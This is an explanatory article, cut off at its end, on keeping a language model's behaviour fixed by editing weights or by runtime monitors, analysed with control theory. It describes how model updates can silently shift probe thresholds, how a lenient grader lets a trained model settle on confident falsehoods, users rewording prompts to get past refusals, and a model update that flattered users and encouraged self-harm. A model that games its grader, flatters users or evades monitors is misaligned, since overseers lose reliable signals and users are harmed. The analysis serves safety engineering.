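# Static weight edits and runtime monitoring as ways to hold a model's behaviour fixed

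## What it means to hold a model's behaviour fixed

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies build these models into chatbots, coding tools and customer-service desks, and they generally want a model to keep behaving as it did in testing, for example by refusing certain requests or keeping its answers short. A developer can write the behaviour into the model's weights (the numbers it computes with) once, before release, or can leave the weights alone, monitor the model while it runs, and act when it departs from the target behaviour. The better choice depends on what is likely to change after release and on who controls the machine that runs the model.

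### Weights, activations and directions

A language model is a neural network, a stack of *layers* that each do arithmetic on lists of numbers and pass the result to the next. The *weights* set how strongly each number in one layer influences the numbers in the following one. A large model has billions of weights, and a training algorithm adjusts them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, in which the model processes a very large and varied body of text, from post-training, which developers then use to shape the model for a purpose.

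The weights are the same for every request, but the *activations* depend on the text. Activations are the numbers that the model computes inside a layer for each token, and they form a vector, typically with thousands of entries. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each token's vector passes through the layers in turn. *VIAS* (2026) explains, as background to a method for steering a model towards several values at once, that each layer reads from this vector and writes to it. The model chooses the next token from the result, so changing the vector partway through the layers can change the answer.

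Many behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to a *direction* among the activations: a vector of length one along which the activations move when the behaviour changes. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, describe the usual way of finding one. For brevity, they run the model on prompts that call for brief answers and on prompts that call for long ones, average the activations in each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the difference to length one:

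$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{brief}} - \bar{h}_{\text{long}}, \qquad d = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose an activation had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for brief answers and (0, −3) for long ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new activation of (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along that direction. This component serves as a crude detector of brevity. Adding three times the direction to the activation raises the component from 2 to 5 and, if the direction is a good one, shortens the answer. Researchers call this *steering*. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the original model returns as soon as the operator stops adding the vector. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) includes the unchanged weights in its definition of steering. Not everything in a model has a single direction. Glass and colleagues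 mention the days of the week, which some models represent as a circle.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on new data, such as a company's support conversations. In full fine-tuning every weight may change. A cheaper and very common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product acts as a correction. For an input $x$, the layer then computes

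$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The pair is called an *adapter*. An operator can keep it separate and swap it for another when the task changes, or add $BA$ to $W_0$ and serve the sum as one ordinary matrix. Either way, the adapter changes the layer's output and the activations in the layers above it.

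### A measure, a target, a tolerance and a test set

No one can check whether a model "still behaves the same" until someone has specified what that means. The specification needs a number that measures the behaviour, a target for that number, a tolerance around the target and a set of prompts on which to take the measurement. Answer length makes a convenient example because a program can count it without anyone's judgement. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the test prompts and $\ell(M, x_i)$ the number of tokens in model $M$'s answer to the $i$-th. The behaviour is fixed, in this sense, as long as

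$$\left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(M, x_i) - L^{*} \right| \le \varepsilon$$

With a target $L^{*}$ of 80 tokens and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 10, any average from 70 to 90 passes.

The details of how a behaviour is measured matter more than the formula. Glass and colleagues measure brevity as the mean length of answers to 300 prompts that invite long explanations, each with an instruction to be very brief. They use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, and they cut answers off at 1,000 tokens. Changing any of these details changes the result. For example, the cap makes an answer that would have run to 5,000 tokens count as 1,000. Many recent models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and operators often turn this down to save money. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language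 Models*, therefore asks testers to report the reasoning setting and to test safety with reasoning both on and off.

A tolerance also has to be wider than the noise. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the average over 300 randomly drawn prompts has a standard error of 50/√300, or about 3 tokens, which is well within a tolerance of 10. With 25 prompts the standard error is 10 tokens, so a model exactly on target would fail about a third of the time. Using the same prompts before and after a change removes much of this noise, because a prompt that draws long answers does so both times.

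Some noise remains when the model samples its tokens at random or when another AI model grades the answers. Kaplan gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, which on 300 answers would be about one bad answer becoming about three. Kaplan's remedy is to first compare two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be zero, so any difference that appears shows how much apparent change is noise. The tester can then report "no change" with a bound on how large a change the test could have missed.

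An average can also conceal a good deal. If half the answers shrink to 20 tokens and half grow to 140, the mean is still 80. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, proposes a statistic that catches some of this. Sort each response into an outcome type, such as answering or abstaining, and compute the share of requests whose type differs between one version and the next:

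$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection from which the requests come. For example, the two outcomes could be "within 120 tokens" and "over 120 tokens". If an update pushes 12 of 300 answers over the limit and brings 12 others under it, the number of overlong answers stays the same, but $D$ is 24/300, or 8%. An update may change outcomes for the better, so this doesn't prove failure, but the developer can see which 24 answers to read. $D$ doesn't count changes within an outcome type, so a wrong answer of 100 tokens counts the same as a right one.

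### Two ways for behaviour to move

Once a specification exists, the measured behaviour can leave its target because the model changed or because the inputs did.

Today's deployed models change only through a *model update*: fine-tuning, a new adapter, a new release, or *quantization*, which stores the weights with less precision to make the model cheaper to run. Between updates, the weights stay fixed. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) concludes that a test result describes the deployed model until the next update, when the model must be tested again. The weights also stay fixed when a chatbot recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, because the system has only added text to the model's input. A model that kept learning from its users would no longer stay in the state that was tested. For that case,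 the essay suggests limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state before it must be evaluated again.

The inputs change through *deployment shift*. People in a new country start using the model, or a company's tool for short factual questions starts to receive legal contracts. Statisticians use the term covariate shift, which *WaXup* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs between training and testing. The weights are unchanged, but the model may receive inputs that its training did not prepare it for.

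A change in the mix of requests and a change in the model's behaviour can have the same effect on average answer length. Suppose that 70% of requests are quick questions, which the model answers in 50 tokens on average, and 30% ask for explanations, which take 150. The mean is 80 tokens. If the mix moves to 40% quick questions and 60% explanations, the mean rises to 110, although the model answers each kind of request just as before. If instead the mix stays the same but an update lengthens quick answers to 80 tokens and explanations to 180, the mean also rises to 110. Someone who watches only the average length of live answers cannot tell these cases apart. Rerunning the test set with the original 70/30 mix distinguishes them, because it gives a mean of 80 in the first case and 110 in the second.

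*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a taxonomy of unnoticed measurement failures, groups silent updates and changing inputs under "model drift" and lists the distribution of output lengths among the indicators to watch. This grouping suits an operator who sees only the symptom, but it is less helpful for choosing a repair, because a fix for changed inputs may be useless when the model has been retrained, and vice versa. *RADE* therefore calls for two test sets at every update, a persistent one to expose changes in the model and a fresh one to reflect changed inputs.

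Customers who reach a model through another company's service may also not know that an update has happened. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, in which the name still refers to the same model but the provider delivers it differently, from *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. These customers are better off rerunning the test set on a schedule than waiting for an announcement.

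### Editing the weights or watching the model run

A *weight edit* is a one-off, permanent change to a model's parameters, meant to produce or remove a particular behaviour. A developer who wants short answers could find the brevity direction and alter the weight matrices to strengthen their output along it. The developer measures the average length on the test set, adjusts the strength until the result is near 80 tokens, and ships the model. The edit adds no computation when the model runs, but nothing in the edited file measures length after that. Whether the behaviour survives someone else's fine-tuning has to be tested.

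A *monitor* scores the running model's inputs, outputs or activations for a chosen condition. For answer length, a few lines of code are enough to count the tokens in each answer and ask the model for a shorter version if there are more than 120. Control engineers would call this counting and correcting a feedback loop, and would call the weight edit open-loop because it acts on a setting chosen in advance.

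Commercial monitors detect things that are harder to count. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests to the Fable 5 model. When a classifier detects a request that concerns cybersecurity or biology and chemistry, or that attempts to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a restricted group, is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted. The two products therefore behave differently on a hacking request even though they share the same weights. Anthropic kept this arrangement in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

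Other monitors read the activations, usually with *probes*, small classifiers that take the activations at one layer and return a score. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, explains that monitors that read only text transfer easily from one model to another but have no access to the model's internal state. Because probes read that state, they depend on the model version whose activations they were trained on, and an update may make them unreliable.

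A company that hosts a model on its own machines can edit the weights, monitor the model at runtime, and reverse a bad update. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. A company that downloads someone else's weights and hosts them can do much the same. A customer who only sends requests to a hosted model can monitor the input and output text, but not the activations.

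Developers who publish weights for anyone to download have far fewer ways to hold a model's behaviour fixed. They can supply a monitor with the model, but Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially disable it, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer has no central point from which to observe use. Developers must rely on indirect evidence, such as modified versions that people host publicly or patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models. A weight edit stays in the downloaded file, but users can retrain the model, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

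### Thresholds and false alarms

A monitor that returns a score needs a *threshold*, the score at or above which it flags an item. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, and it is easily confused with the share of all traffic that the monitor flags. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% figure includes both justified and mistaken interventions.

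The *AUC* (area under the curve, after the graph from which analysts compute it) judges a monitor without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every harmful item outscores every harmless one. Take a monitor with a threshold of 7, and suppose that something later adds 2 to every score:

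| Items | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary | 900 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless, borderline | 90 | 5 | 7 |
| Harmless, alarming | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Harmful, mild | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Harmful, blatant | 80 | 9 | 11 |

Before the change, the monitor flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless items, a false-positive rate of 1%, and catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones. There are 100,000 ways to pair a harmful item with a harmless one. The harmful item scores higher in all but the 200 pairs that match one of the 20 mild harmful items with one of the 10 alarming harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.998. The change keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.998 afterwards. But the 90 borderline harmless items now reach the threshold, which raises the false-positive rate to 10%. On a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, false alarms would rise from 10,000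 to 100,000. If the change had instead subtracted 3 from every score, the monitor would have flagged nothing, and the AUC would still have been 0.998.

An ordinary model update can do this. A linear probe computes its score as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ and $b$ were fixed when the probe was trained. If the update moves every activation by the same vector $\delta$, every score moves by $w \cdot \delta$. In the table's example, changing the threshold to 9 is enough to restore both the old false-positive rate and the old share of harmful items caught. But the operator first has to notice the shift. AUC does not reveal it, and neither does the share of harmful items caught at a false-positive rate of exactly 1% if the tester picks a new threshold after the update to reach that rate. The operator can detect the shift by counting how many known harmless items the updated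 system flags at the old threshold.

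## What control theory says about fixed settings and feedback

Engineers had to choose between fixed settings and continuous correction long before language models existed. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies this choice, has exact results about which changes a correcting mechanism removes and which it lets through. For some of these results, the arithmetic applies directly to language models, while others are useful only as warnings about what could go wrong.

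### The parts of a control loop

A car's cruise control has all the standard parts of a feedback loop. The *plant* is the thing whose behaviour matters, here the car, and its output is the speed. The *sensor* is the speedometer. The driver chooses a *setpoint*, say 20 metres per second. The *controller* subtracts the measured speed from the setpoint to get the *error* and computes a correction from it. The *actuator*, here the throttle, applies the correction. A hill is a *disturbance*, something outside the loop that pushes the output away from the setpoint.

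Open-loop control does not use a sensor. The driver finds the pedal position that gives 20 m/s on a level road and wedges the pedal there. Feedback control, also called closed-loop control, keeps measuring the speed and correcting it. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a standard textbook, simulates a car that meets a slope of 4 degrees. With feedback, the speed error stays below 1 m/s and the car regains its set speed after 20 seconds, because the controller opens the throttle from 17% to almost full. By the book's simplified equations, a car with a wedged pedal would lose about 6.5 m/s in the first ten seconds of the climb. In another of the book's simulations, a single controller brings vehicles with masses from 1,000 to 3,000 kg to the set speed in about five seconds without any information about their mass.

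Engineers also use *feedforward*, which measures the disturbance instead of the output. A car with a map of the hills could open the throttle before a climb slowed it down. Feedback can act only after an error appears, as Åström and Murray point out, while feedforward can act earlier. But feedforward needs an accurate model of the plant, or the correction will be the wrong size or come at the wrong time.

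### Black's amplifier

Long telephone lines in the 1920s needed many amplifiers in a row, and the gain of a vacuum-tube amplifier (the ratio of its output to its input) drifted. These errors multiplied along the line, so if each of twenty amplifiers lost 20% of its gain, the signal at the far end would fall to $0.8^{20}$, or about 1% of what it should be. According to *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier*, Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, thought of a remedy on 2 August 1927, after years of study and many failures. His idea was to build an amplifier with far more gain than the line needed and then subtract a small, fixed fraction of its output from its input.

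Let $A$ be the gain of the amplifier alone, $b$ the fraction of the output that returns, $x$ the input and $y$ the output. The amplifier now receives $x - by$, so

$$y = A(x - by), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad G = \frac{y}{x} = \frac{A}{1 + Ab}$$

$G$ is the closed-loop gain. To find out how much a small change in $A$ matters, differentiate $G$, which gives $1/(1+Ab)^2$, and multiply by $A/G$ to turn the answer into a ratio of percentages:

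$$S = \frac{dG/G}{dA/A} = \frac{1}{1 + Ab}$$

This ratio is the *sensitivity*, the fraction of a relative change in the plant that still reaches the output. The product $Ab$ is the *loop gain*. In this circuit, the tube amplifier is the plant, the resistors that set $b$ act as the sensor, and the incoming signal acts as the setpoint.

*Characteristics of Feedback Control Systems I*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of an amplifier with gain $A$ = 10,000 and feedback gain $b$ = 0.01. The loop gain is 100, and the sensitivity of the overall gain to changes in $A$ is 1/101. The table compares this amplifier with one that has a gain of 100 and no feedback.

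| Case | $A$ | $b$ | Overall gain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain amplifier loses 20% | 80 | 0 | 80 | −20% |
| Feedback amplifier as designed | 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.0 | – |
| Its tubes lose 20% | 8,000 | 0.01 | 98.8 | −0.25% |
| Its sensor factor rises 20% | 10,000 | 0.012 | 82.6 | −16.5% |

The sensitivity formula predicts a loss of 0.20% in the third row. The true loss is a little higher because the loop gain drops from 100 to 80. Twenty feedback amplifiers in series, each with tubes 20% weaker, would deliver about 95% of the intended signal.

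As the last row shows, feedback suppresses change in the plant but passes on error in the sensor. Differentiating $G$ with respect to $b$ gives a relative sensitivity of $-Ab/(1+Ab)$, and the size of this number and $S$ always add up to 1. Raising the loop gain to reduce sensitivity to the plant therefore increases sensitivity to the sensor. Feedback worked well for Black because resistors hold their values far better than tubes do. It would be a bad choice with a sensor less steady than the plant. For example, a plain amplifier whose gain drifts by 5% is better than a feedback amplifier whose $b$ drifts by 20%. LibreTexts' *Advantages of Feedback* also notes that feedback cannot reduce noise or drift at the amplifier's own input, and so cannot reveal a signal that is undetectable by other means.

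### Steady-state error and integral action

Answer length, the previous section's example, also illustrates other things a feedback loop can and cannot do. Suppose an update lengthens a model's average answer from 80 tokens to 120. The operator can shorten answers with an instruction of adjustable strength, measured here, for simplicity, as the number of tokens it removes.

The simplest rule is *proportional control*, which makes the correction $k$ times the remaining error $e$. The error then settles where $e = 40 - ke$, or

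$$e = \frac{40}{1+k}$$

With $k$ = 3 the answers settle at 90 tokens, and with $k$ = 9 at 84. They never settle at 80, because there would be no error to correct there, and without a correction the answers would return to 120. Engineers call the remaining gap *steady-state error*. Åström and Murray simulate a system in which gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%. Raising the gain shrinks the error but makes that system oscillate more before it settles.

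*Integral action* removes the remaining error by accumulating corrections. Each day the operator adds, say, half of that day's error to the correction already in place, so the average length goes 120, 100, 90, 85, and on towards 80. The system cannot settle with a constant error, because the accumulated correction would still be growing every day. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, stresses that this holds for nonlinear plants too, as long as the loop is stable, so it is one of the few results in control theory that might apply to something as complicated as a language model.

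The loop has two limitations. First, the actuator may be too weak. If the strongest instruction removes only 30 tokens, the answers stay at 90 however long the operator waits. Second, and more seriously, the loop eliminates only the measured error. If the counter reads 10% low, the loop will hold the reading at exactly 80 tokens while the true length is 89. A token counter is unlikely to be that inaccurate, but a classifier that scores flattery or deception could easily be worse.

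### Delay, instability and Bode's integral

Timing can turn a helpful correction into a harmful one. Suppose the operator adds the whole of each day's error to the correction. If yesterday's figures are ready this morning, the average goes from 120 to 80 in one step. Now let the log analysis take one day longer. The average stays at 120 for a second day, drops to 80 on the third and falls to 40 on the fourth, because the operator has just received the second day's figures and corrected for them again. From the first day on it goes

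$$120,\ 120,\ 80,\ 40,\ 40,\ 80,\ 120,\ 120,\ 80,\ \dots$$

and never settles. Any stronger correction makes the swings grow. Adding only a quarter of the error cures them, but after six days the average has still only come down to 87.5. The usual price of delay is a slower loop.

A slower feedback loop may not be able to stabilise a system that is unstable without control. Åström gives the example of balancing a stick on end. A person with a neural delay of 0.07 seconds can balance a stick of about half a metre or more, while a camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one of 4 centimetres. Shorter sticks fall before the correction arrives. Similarly, if an AI agent can delete a database in a few seconds, a reviewer who reads its logs overnight will be too late to prevent it.

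A stable loop that removes a lasting shift can still amplify quick fluctuations. In the earlier example, the operator adds half of each day's error, with no extra delay. If traffic makes answers 10 tokens too long one day and 10 too short the next, each correction arrives just as the disturbance reverses, and the loop turns swings of 10 tokens into swings of 13.

Hendrik Bode, who also worked at Bell Labs, found a general law behind this. For signals that vary in time, the loop gain becomes a function $L$ of frequency, and $|S(i\omega)| = 1/|1 + L(i\omega)|$ is the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$. Bode's integral is

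$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(i\omega)|\, d\omega = \pi \sum_k p_k$$

where the $p_k$ are the unstable poles of $L$, which measure how fast the system would run away without correction. If there are none, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative wherever the loop reduces disturbances, so it has to be positive somewhere else, where the loop amplifies them. Engineers call this the waterbed effect: push the curve down in one place and it rises in another. Unstable poles make the bargain worse. Åström and Murray apply the integral to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with unstable pitch, and estimate that holding it steady against slow disturbances amplifies faster ones, such as gusts, by about three quarters.

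The law applies only if the loop is linear, its properties do not change over time, it is stable once closed, and $L$ falls off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. Åström and Murray give a loop that breaks the last condition, $L(s) = k/(s+1)$, and it reduces disturbances at every frequency. Åström's general version of the integral accounts for such cases with an extra term, which here equals $-\pi k/2$. Chen, in *Principles of Feedback Design*, notes that real mechanical systems usually have little gain at high frequencies, so engineers can seldom reduce disturbances at every frequency. Bode's integral does not apply directly to a language model, which is not a linear system. A late correction can still make swings worse, as it did in the example, where the operator's correction came a day after its cause.

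### A language model as the plant

With the model as the plant, the common safeguards turn out to be quite different devices.

| Safeguard | What it measures in use | What it changes | Nearest control term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Nothing | The model, once | A rebuilt plant, run open-loop |
| Monitor that only alerts | Requests, answers or activations | Nothing | A sensor without an actuator |
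| Monitor that blocks answers | Answers or activations | Whether the user sees the answer | A switch on the output |
| Classifier that reroutes requests | Requests | Which model answers | Feedforward |
| Token counter that asks for a shorter draft | Each draft | The next draft | Feedback |

A developer who tunes a weight edit on a test set does use feedback, but that loop ends at release. The wedged pedal is an imperfect analogy because a wedge does not change the engine, whereas a weight edit changes the plant itself, the $A$ in the amplifier formula. Later fine-tuning changes $A$ too. Still, open-loop control adds no delay or measurement noise, cannot oscillate, and does not rely on a sensor that could be wrong. If neither the model nor its inputs change, a well-tuned edit keeps the model's behaviour on target.

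A monitor that only sends alerts becomes part of a feedback loop when someone reads the alerts and acts on them. That person is then both the controller and the actuator, and the delay is the time they take to respond. If nobody reads the alerts, the system is open-loop, although it still keeps a record of them.

Blocking looks more like a thermostat, Åström and Murray's example of *on-off control*, which gives full heat below the setpoint and none above it. Unlike the heater, which changes the temperature the thermostat measures next, a block doesn't change the model, so the model will produce the same kind of answer to the next request. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful and the monitor blocks 95% of those. Users then see harmful answers at a rate of 0.05%. If an update raises the model's rate to 3%, users see 0.15%. The monitor is still valuable because it makes harmful answers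 twenty times rarer, but the rate users see has tripled along with the model's, so the sensitivity is 1 in relative terms, the measure used for the amplifier.

To hold steady the rate at which harmful answers reach users, the operator would have to measure it and tighten the threshold when it rose. The monitor can't measure this rate, because the harmful answers that reach users are the ones it missed. The operator must find them another way, for example by having people review a random sample of released answers.

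Classifiers that inspect requests, like those that guard Anthropic's Fable 5, are feedforward. They act before any harmful text exists, but they depend on predicting well what the model would have done with the request. The token counter is close to a textbook feedback loop because it has a numerical setpoint and a reliable sensor. Methods that correct activations during generation are even closer, and some of them use standard industrial controllers.

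The analogy is weakest at the sensor. Black's resistors were separate from the tubes and did not age with them. A probe depends on the model it monitors, so one update can change both $A$ and $b$, and the loop passes almost all of the change in $b$ on to the behaviour. A token counter avoids this problem because it works on finished text.

Users can also adapt to a model's defences, whereas a hill doesn't change in response to a car's cruise control. A user who wants a forbidden answer will try one wording after another until something works. Control theory can handle hostile disturbances if they have a known maximum size, such as the strongest wind an aircraft must withstand. Prompts have no comparable scale, because changing a few words can affect the output more than changing a thousand.

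### The case for formal control theory

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. According to Perrier, much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, without the mathematics needed to generalise the results or compare techniques. Researchers also lack a common map of where each safeguard acts and how it affects the rest. For instance, a badly designed data pipeline can undermine a sophisticated output filter. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, from physical hardware up to society, each with its own measurements and controls.

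A toy model shows what the mathematics would look like. Let $w_t$ be the model's weights at step $t$, $u_t$ the training update and $y_t$ a single number that measures safety, such as a toxicity score:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise, and $c$ is a known list of numbers that converts weights into the score. Standard theory then gives an estimator for the weights and a feedback rule for the updates that together minimise a chosen objective on average. This guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions that the score is a linear function of the weights and that $c$ is known. If both held for toxicity, a developer could change the score by $\Delta$ by adding $\Delta\, c/\lVert c\rVert^2$ to the weights. In an actual network the effect of one weight depends on the other weights and on the prompt, and nobody has such a $c$.

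A guarantee that holds for the assumed model can also fail when the real system differs from that model. Åström and Murray design a steering controller for a vehicle from the same two parts, an estimator and a feedback rule. Its calculated responses are well damped, but it amplifies some disturbances thirteenfold, and a small error in the vehicle model could make it unstable. Different settings reduce the worst amplification to a factor of 1.34. This partly supports Perrier's argument, because formal analysis exposed the flaw. But the analysis needed equations for the vehicle, and no comparable equations exist for a chatbot's honesty.

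Critics say that models with billions of weights are too complex and too nonlinear for control theory. Perrier answers that stochastic and robust control exist to deal with uncertainty, and that even an approximate model can yield useful bounds. Critics also worry that the calculations are intractable, and Perrier replies that engineers already run approximate controllers in real time. A third objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier responds that this threatens every method that optimises something, and that control theory at least has tools for planning against an opponent who games the measure. That is a fair reply, but the amplifier shows why the problem is especially serious for feedback, because a loop that enforces its sensor's reading more closely also carries more of the sensor's errors into the system's behaviour.

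In work that combines language models with formal control, the language model usually helps control another system rather than being the system under control (the "plant"). Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems such as robots and power grids in which a language model chooses goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller in an inner loop keeps the machinery stable every millisecond. They treat the model's response time as a delay and its false statements as disturbances of limited size. If the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the model's errors are bounded with high probability, the whole system should stay near its target. Du and Chan present this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the general lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem. These systems also have the advantage that their outputs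 are speeds and voltages, which different instruments measure with roughly the same results.

High-level behaviour has no agreed continuous measure of that kind. Two careful readers may disagree about which of two answers is more honest, and neither could say by how much. A controller needs a number to calculate an error, and the derivative in the sensitivity formula needs a continuous scale. A developer can construct a number, such as the share of 300 test answers that a grader marks as dishonest, and correct the model towards a target value. The grader is then the sensor, so if it is lenient towards confident falsehoods, the loop will settle on a model that tells them. A feedback loop also cannot choose its own setpoint. A driver using cruise control knows the right speed, but people still disagree about how a model should behave.

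## Writing a behaviour into the weights

A weight edit does not monitor the model after release, so its quality depends on how the developer builds and tests it beforehand. A developer can calculate the edit from a direction in the activations, solve for it from a list of facts to change, or subtract one fine-tuned model's weights from another's.

### From a direction to an edited matrix

Glass and colleagues use the brevity direction $d$ from the first section to shorten a model's answers. They compute a separate direction for each layer from prompts such as "Explain the stock market", run with and without an instruction to be very brief.

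The edit changes matrices whose outputs the model adds to a token's vector. Each layer has two of them: one at the end of the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and one at the end of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. If such a matrix $W$ receives an input $z$, its output is $h = Wz$. The edited matrix is

$$W' = W - a\,dd^{\top}W \ \text{ (to weaken)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad W' = W + a\,dd^{\top}W \ \text{ (to strengthen)}$$

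The number $d^{\top}Wz$ is the output's component along $d$, and multiplying it by $d$ gives the part of the output along $d$. The strength $a$ sets how much of that part the edit removes or adds. If $d$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the original output is (5, 5), the component is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the part of the output along $d$ is (4.2, 5.6).

| Edit | Output | Component along $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 7 |
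| Weaken, $a$ = 0.5 | (2.9, 2.2) | 3.5 |
| Weaken, $a$ = 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Strengthen, $a$ = 0.5 | (7.1, 7.8) | 10.5 |

Strengthening multiplies the existing component, so, as Glass and colleagues note, it cannot create a behaviour that has no component to begin with. It can also move activations away from the behaviour, because a negative component becomes more negative. In the two-entry example from the first section, the average activation was (3, 1) for brief answers and (0, −3) for long ones, which gives components of 2.6 and −2.4. Strengthening with $a$ = 0.5 turns these into 3.9 and −3.6, so the activations for long answers move further from brevity. In a real model, both average components may lie on the same side of zero, but a developer has to check.

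The strength also has to vary by layer. When Glass and colleagues used $a$ = 1 everywhere, the models produced degenerate text. They therefore let an optimiser try 200 combinations of direction and layer strengths, and scored each on answer length and on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities $q$ have moved from the original's $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

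If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, a shift to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.51. Glass and colleagues measured this divergence on 100 harmless prompts and, among the settings that shortened answers by more than 35%, kept the one with the lowest divergence. Across five models, the average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Every test prompt included the instruction to be brief, so the result shows that the edited models follow that instruction more strongly, but not how long their answers are without it.

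### Why the edit equals steering at run time

An operator could get the same effect without touching the weights, by changing the matrix's output each time the model runs. For weakening, this means replacing $h$ with $h - a\,d(d^{\top}h)$. Substituting $h = Wz$ gives

$$h' = Wz - a\,d\,(d^{\top}Wz) = (W - a\,dd^{\top}W)\,z = W'z$$

The two are equal for every input $z$, so the developer can do the multiplication once, save $W'$ and ship a file that needs no extra computation. The proof for strengthening is the same with a plus sign.

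This equality holds for the output of one matrix. A token's vector is a running sum of many such outputs, and a *skip connection* carries earlier contributions past each layer unchanged. Steering the whole vector also changes those earlier contributions, and does so again at every layer where the operator applies it. Suppose the developer halves the strength of a direction in three layers, and the first of these layers contributes a component of 8 along that direction. The weight edit halves this contribution once, to 4, while steering the whole vector halves it three times, to 1.

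The simplest kind of steering adds a constant offset, $h' = Wz + c\,d$. No change to $W$ can reproduce this, because any matrix returns zero when the input $z$ is zero, while the steered output should be $c\,d$. The offset has to go in the *bias*, a fixed vector that a layer adds after multiplying by $W$. If the layer computes $Wz + b$, the developer replaces $b$ with $b + c\,d$. Many models, including the Llama family, have no bias in these layers, so the developer would have to add one.

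Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, fold in a richer correction, which varies with the activation. They train a probe whose score is quadratic, $f(x) = x^{\top}Qx + w^{\top}x + c$, and steer along its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest:

$$x + \alpha\nabla f(x) = (I + 2\alpha Q)\,x + \alpha w$$

For a quadratic probe, the correction is a fixed matrix times $x$ plus a fixed vector, so it can be written into the weights. If the layer's output is $x = Wz + b$, the new weights are $(I + 2\alpha Q)W$ and the new bias is $(I + 2\alpha Q)b + \alpha w$. The brevity edit is the special case with $2\alpha Q = \pm a\,dd^{\top}$ and $w = 0$. Zhu and Khalili prove that this is impossible for any smooth probe beyond the quadratic, because a fixed matrix and vector can reproduce only a gradient that changes at a constant rate. They also acknowledge that the skip connection has no matrix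 into which the correction can be written, so steering the whole running sum generally still needs computation at run time.

The extra flexibility brought a modest gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Llama-2-7B answered 41.6% truthfully with the quadratic correction and 39.5% with a difference-of-means direction. When Zhu and Khalili replaced the varying correction with its average, the figure fell to 38.6%, which suggests that the gain came from adapting to each activation. Their results do not fully support their claim that quadratic steering gave the lowest success rate under all three attacks meant to get round refusals. A rival method stopped one of these attacks completely, with some loss of mathematical ability, while quadratic steering let 9% through.

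### Editing individual facts

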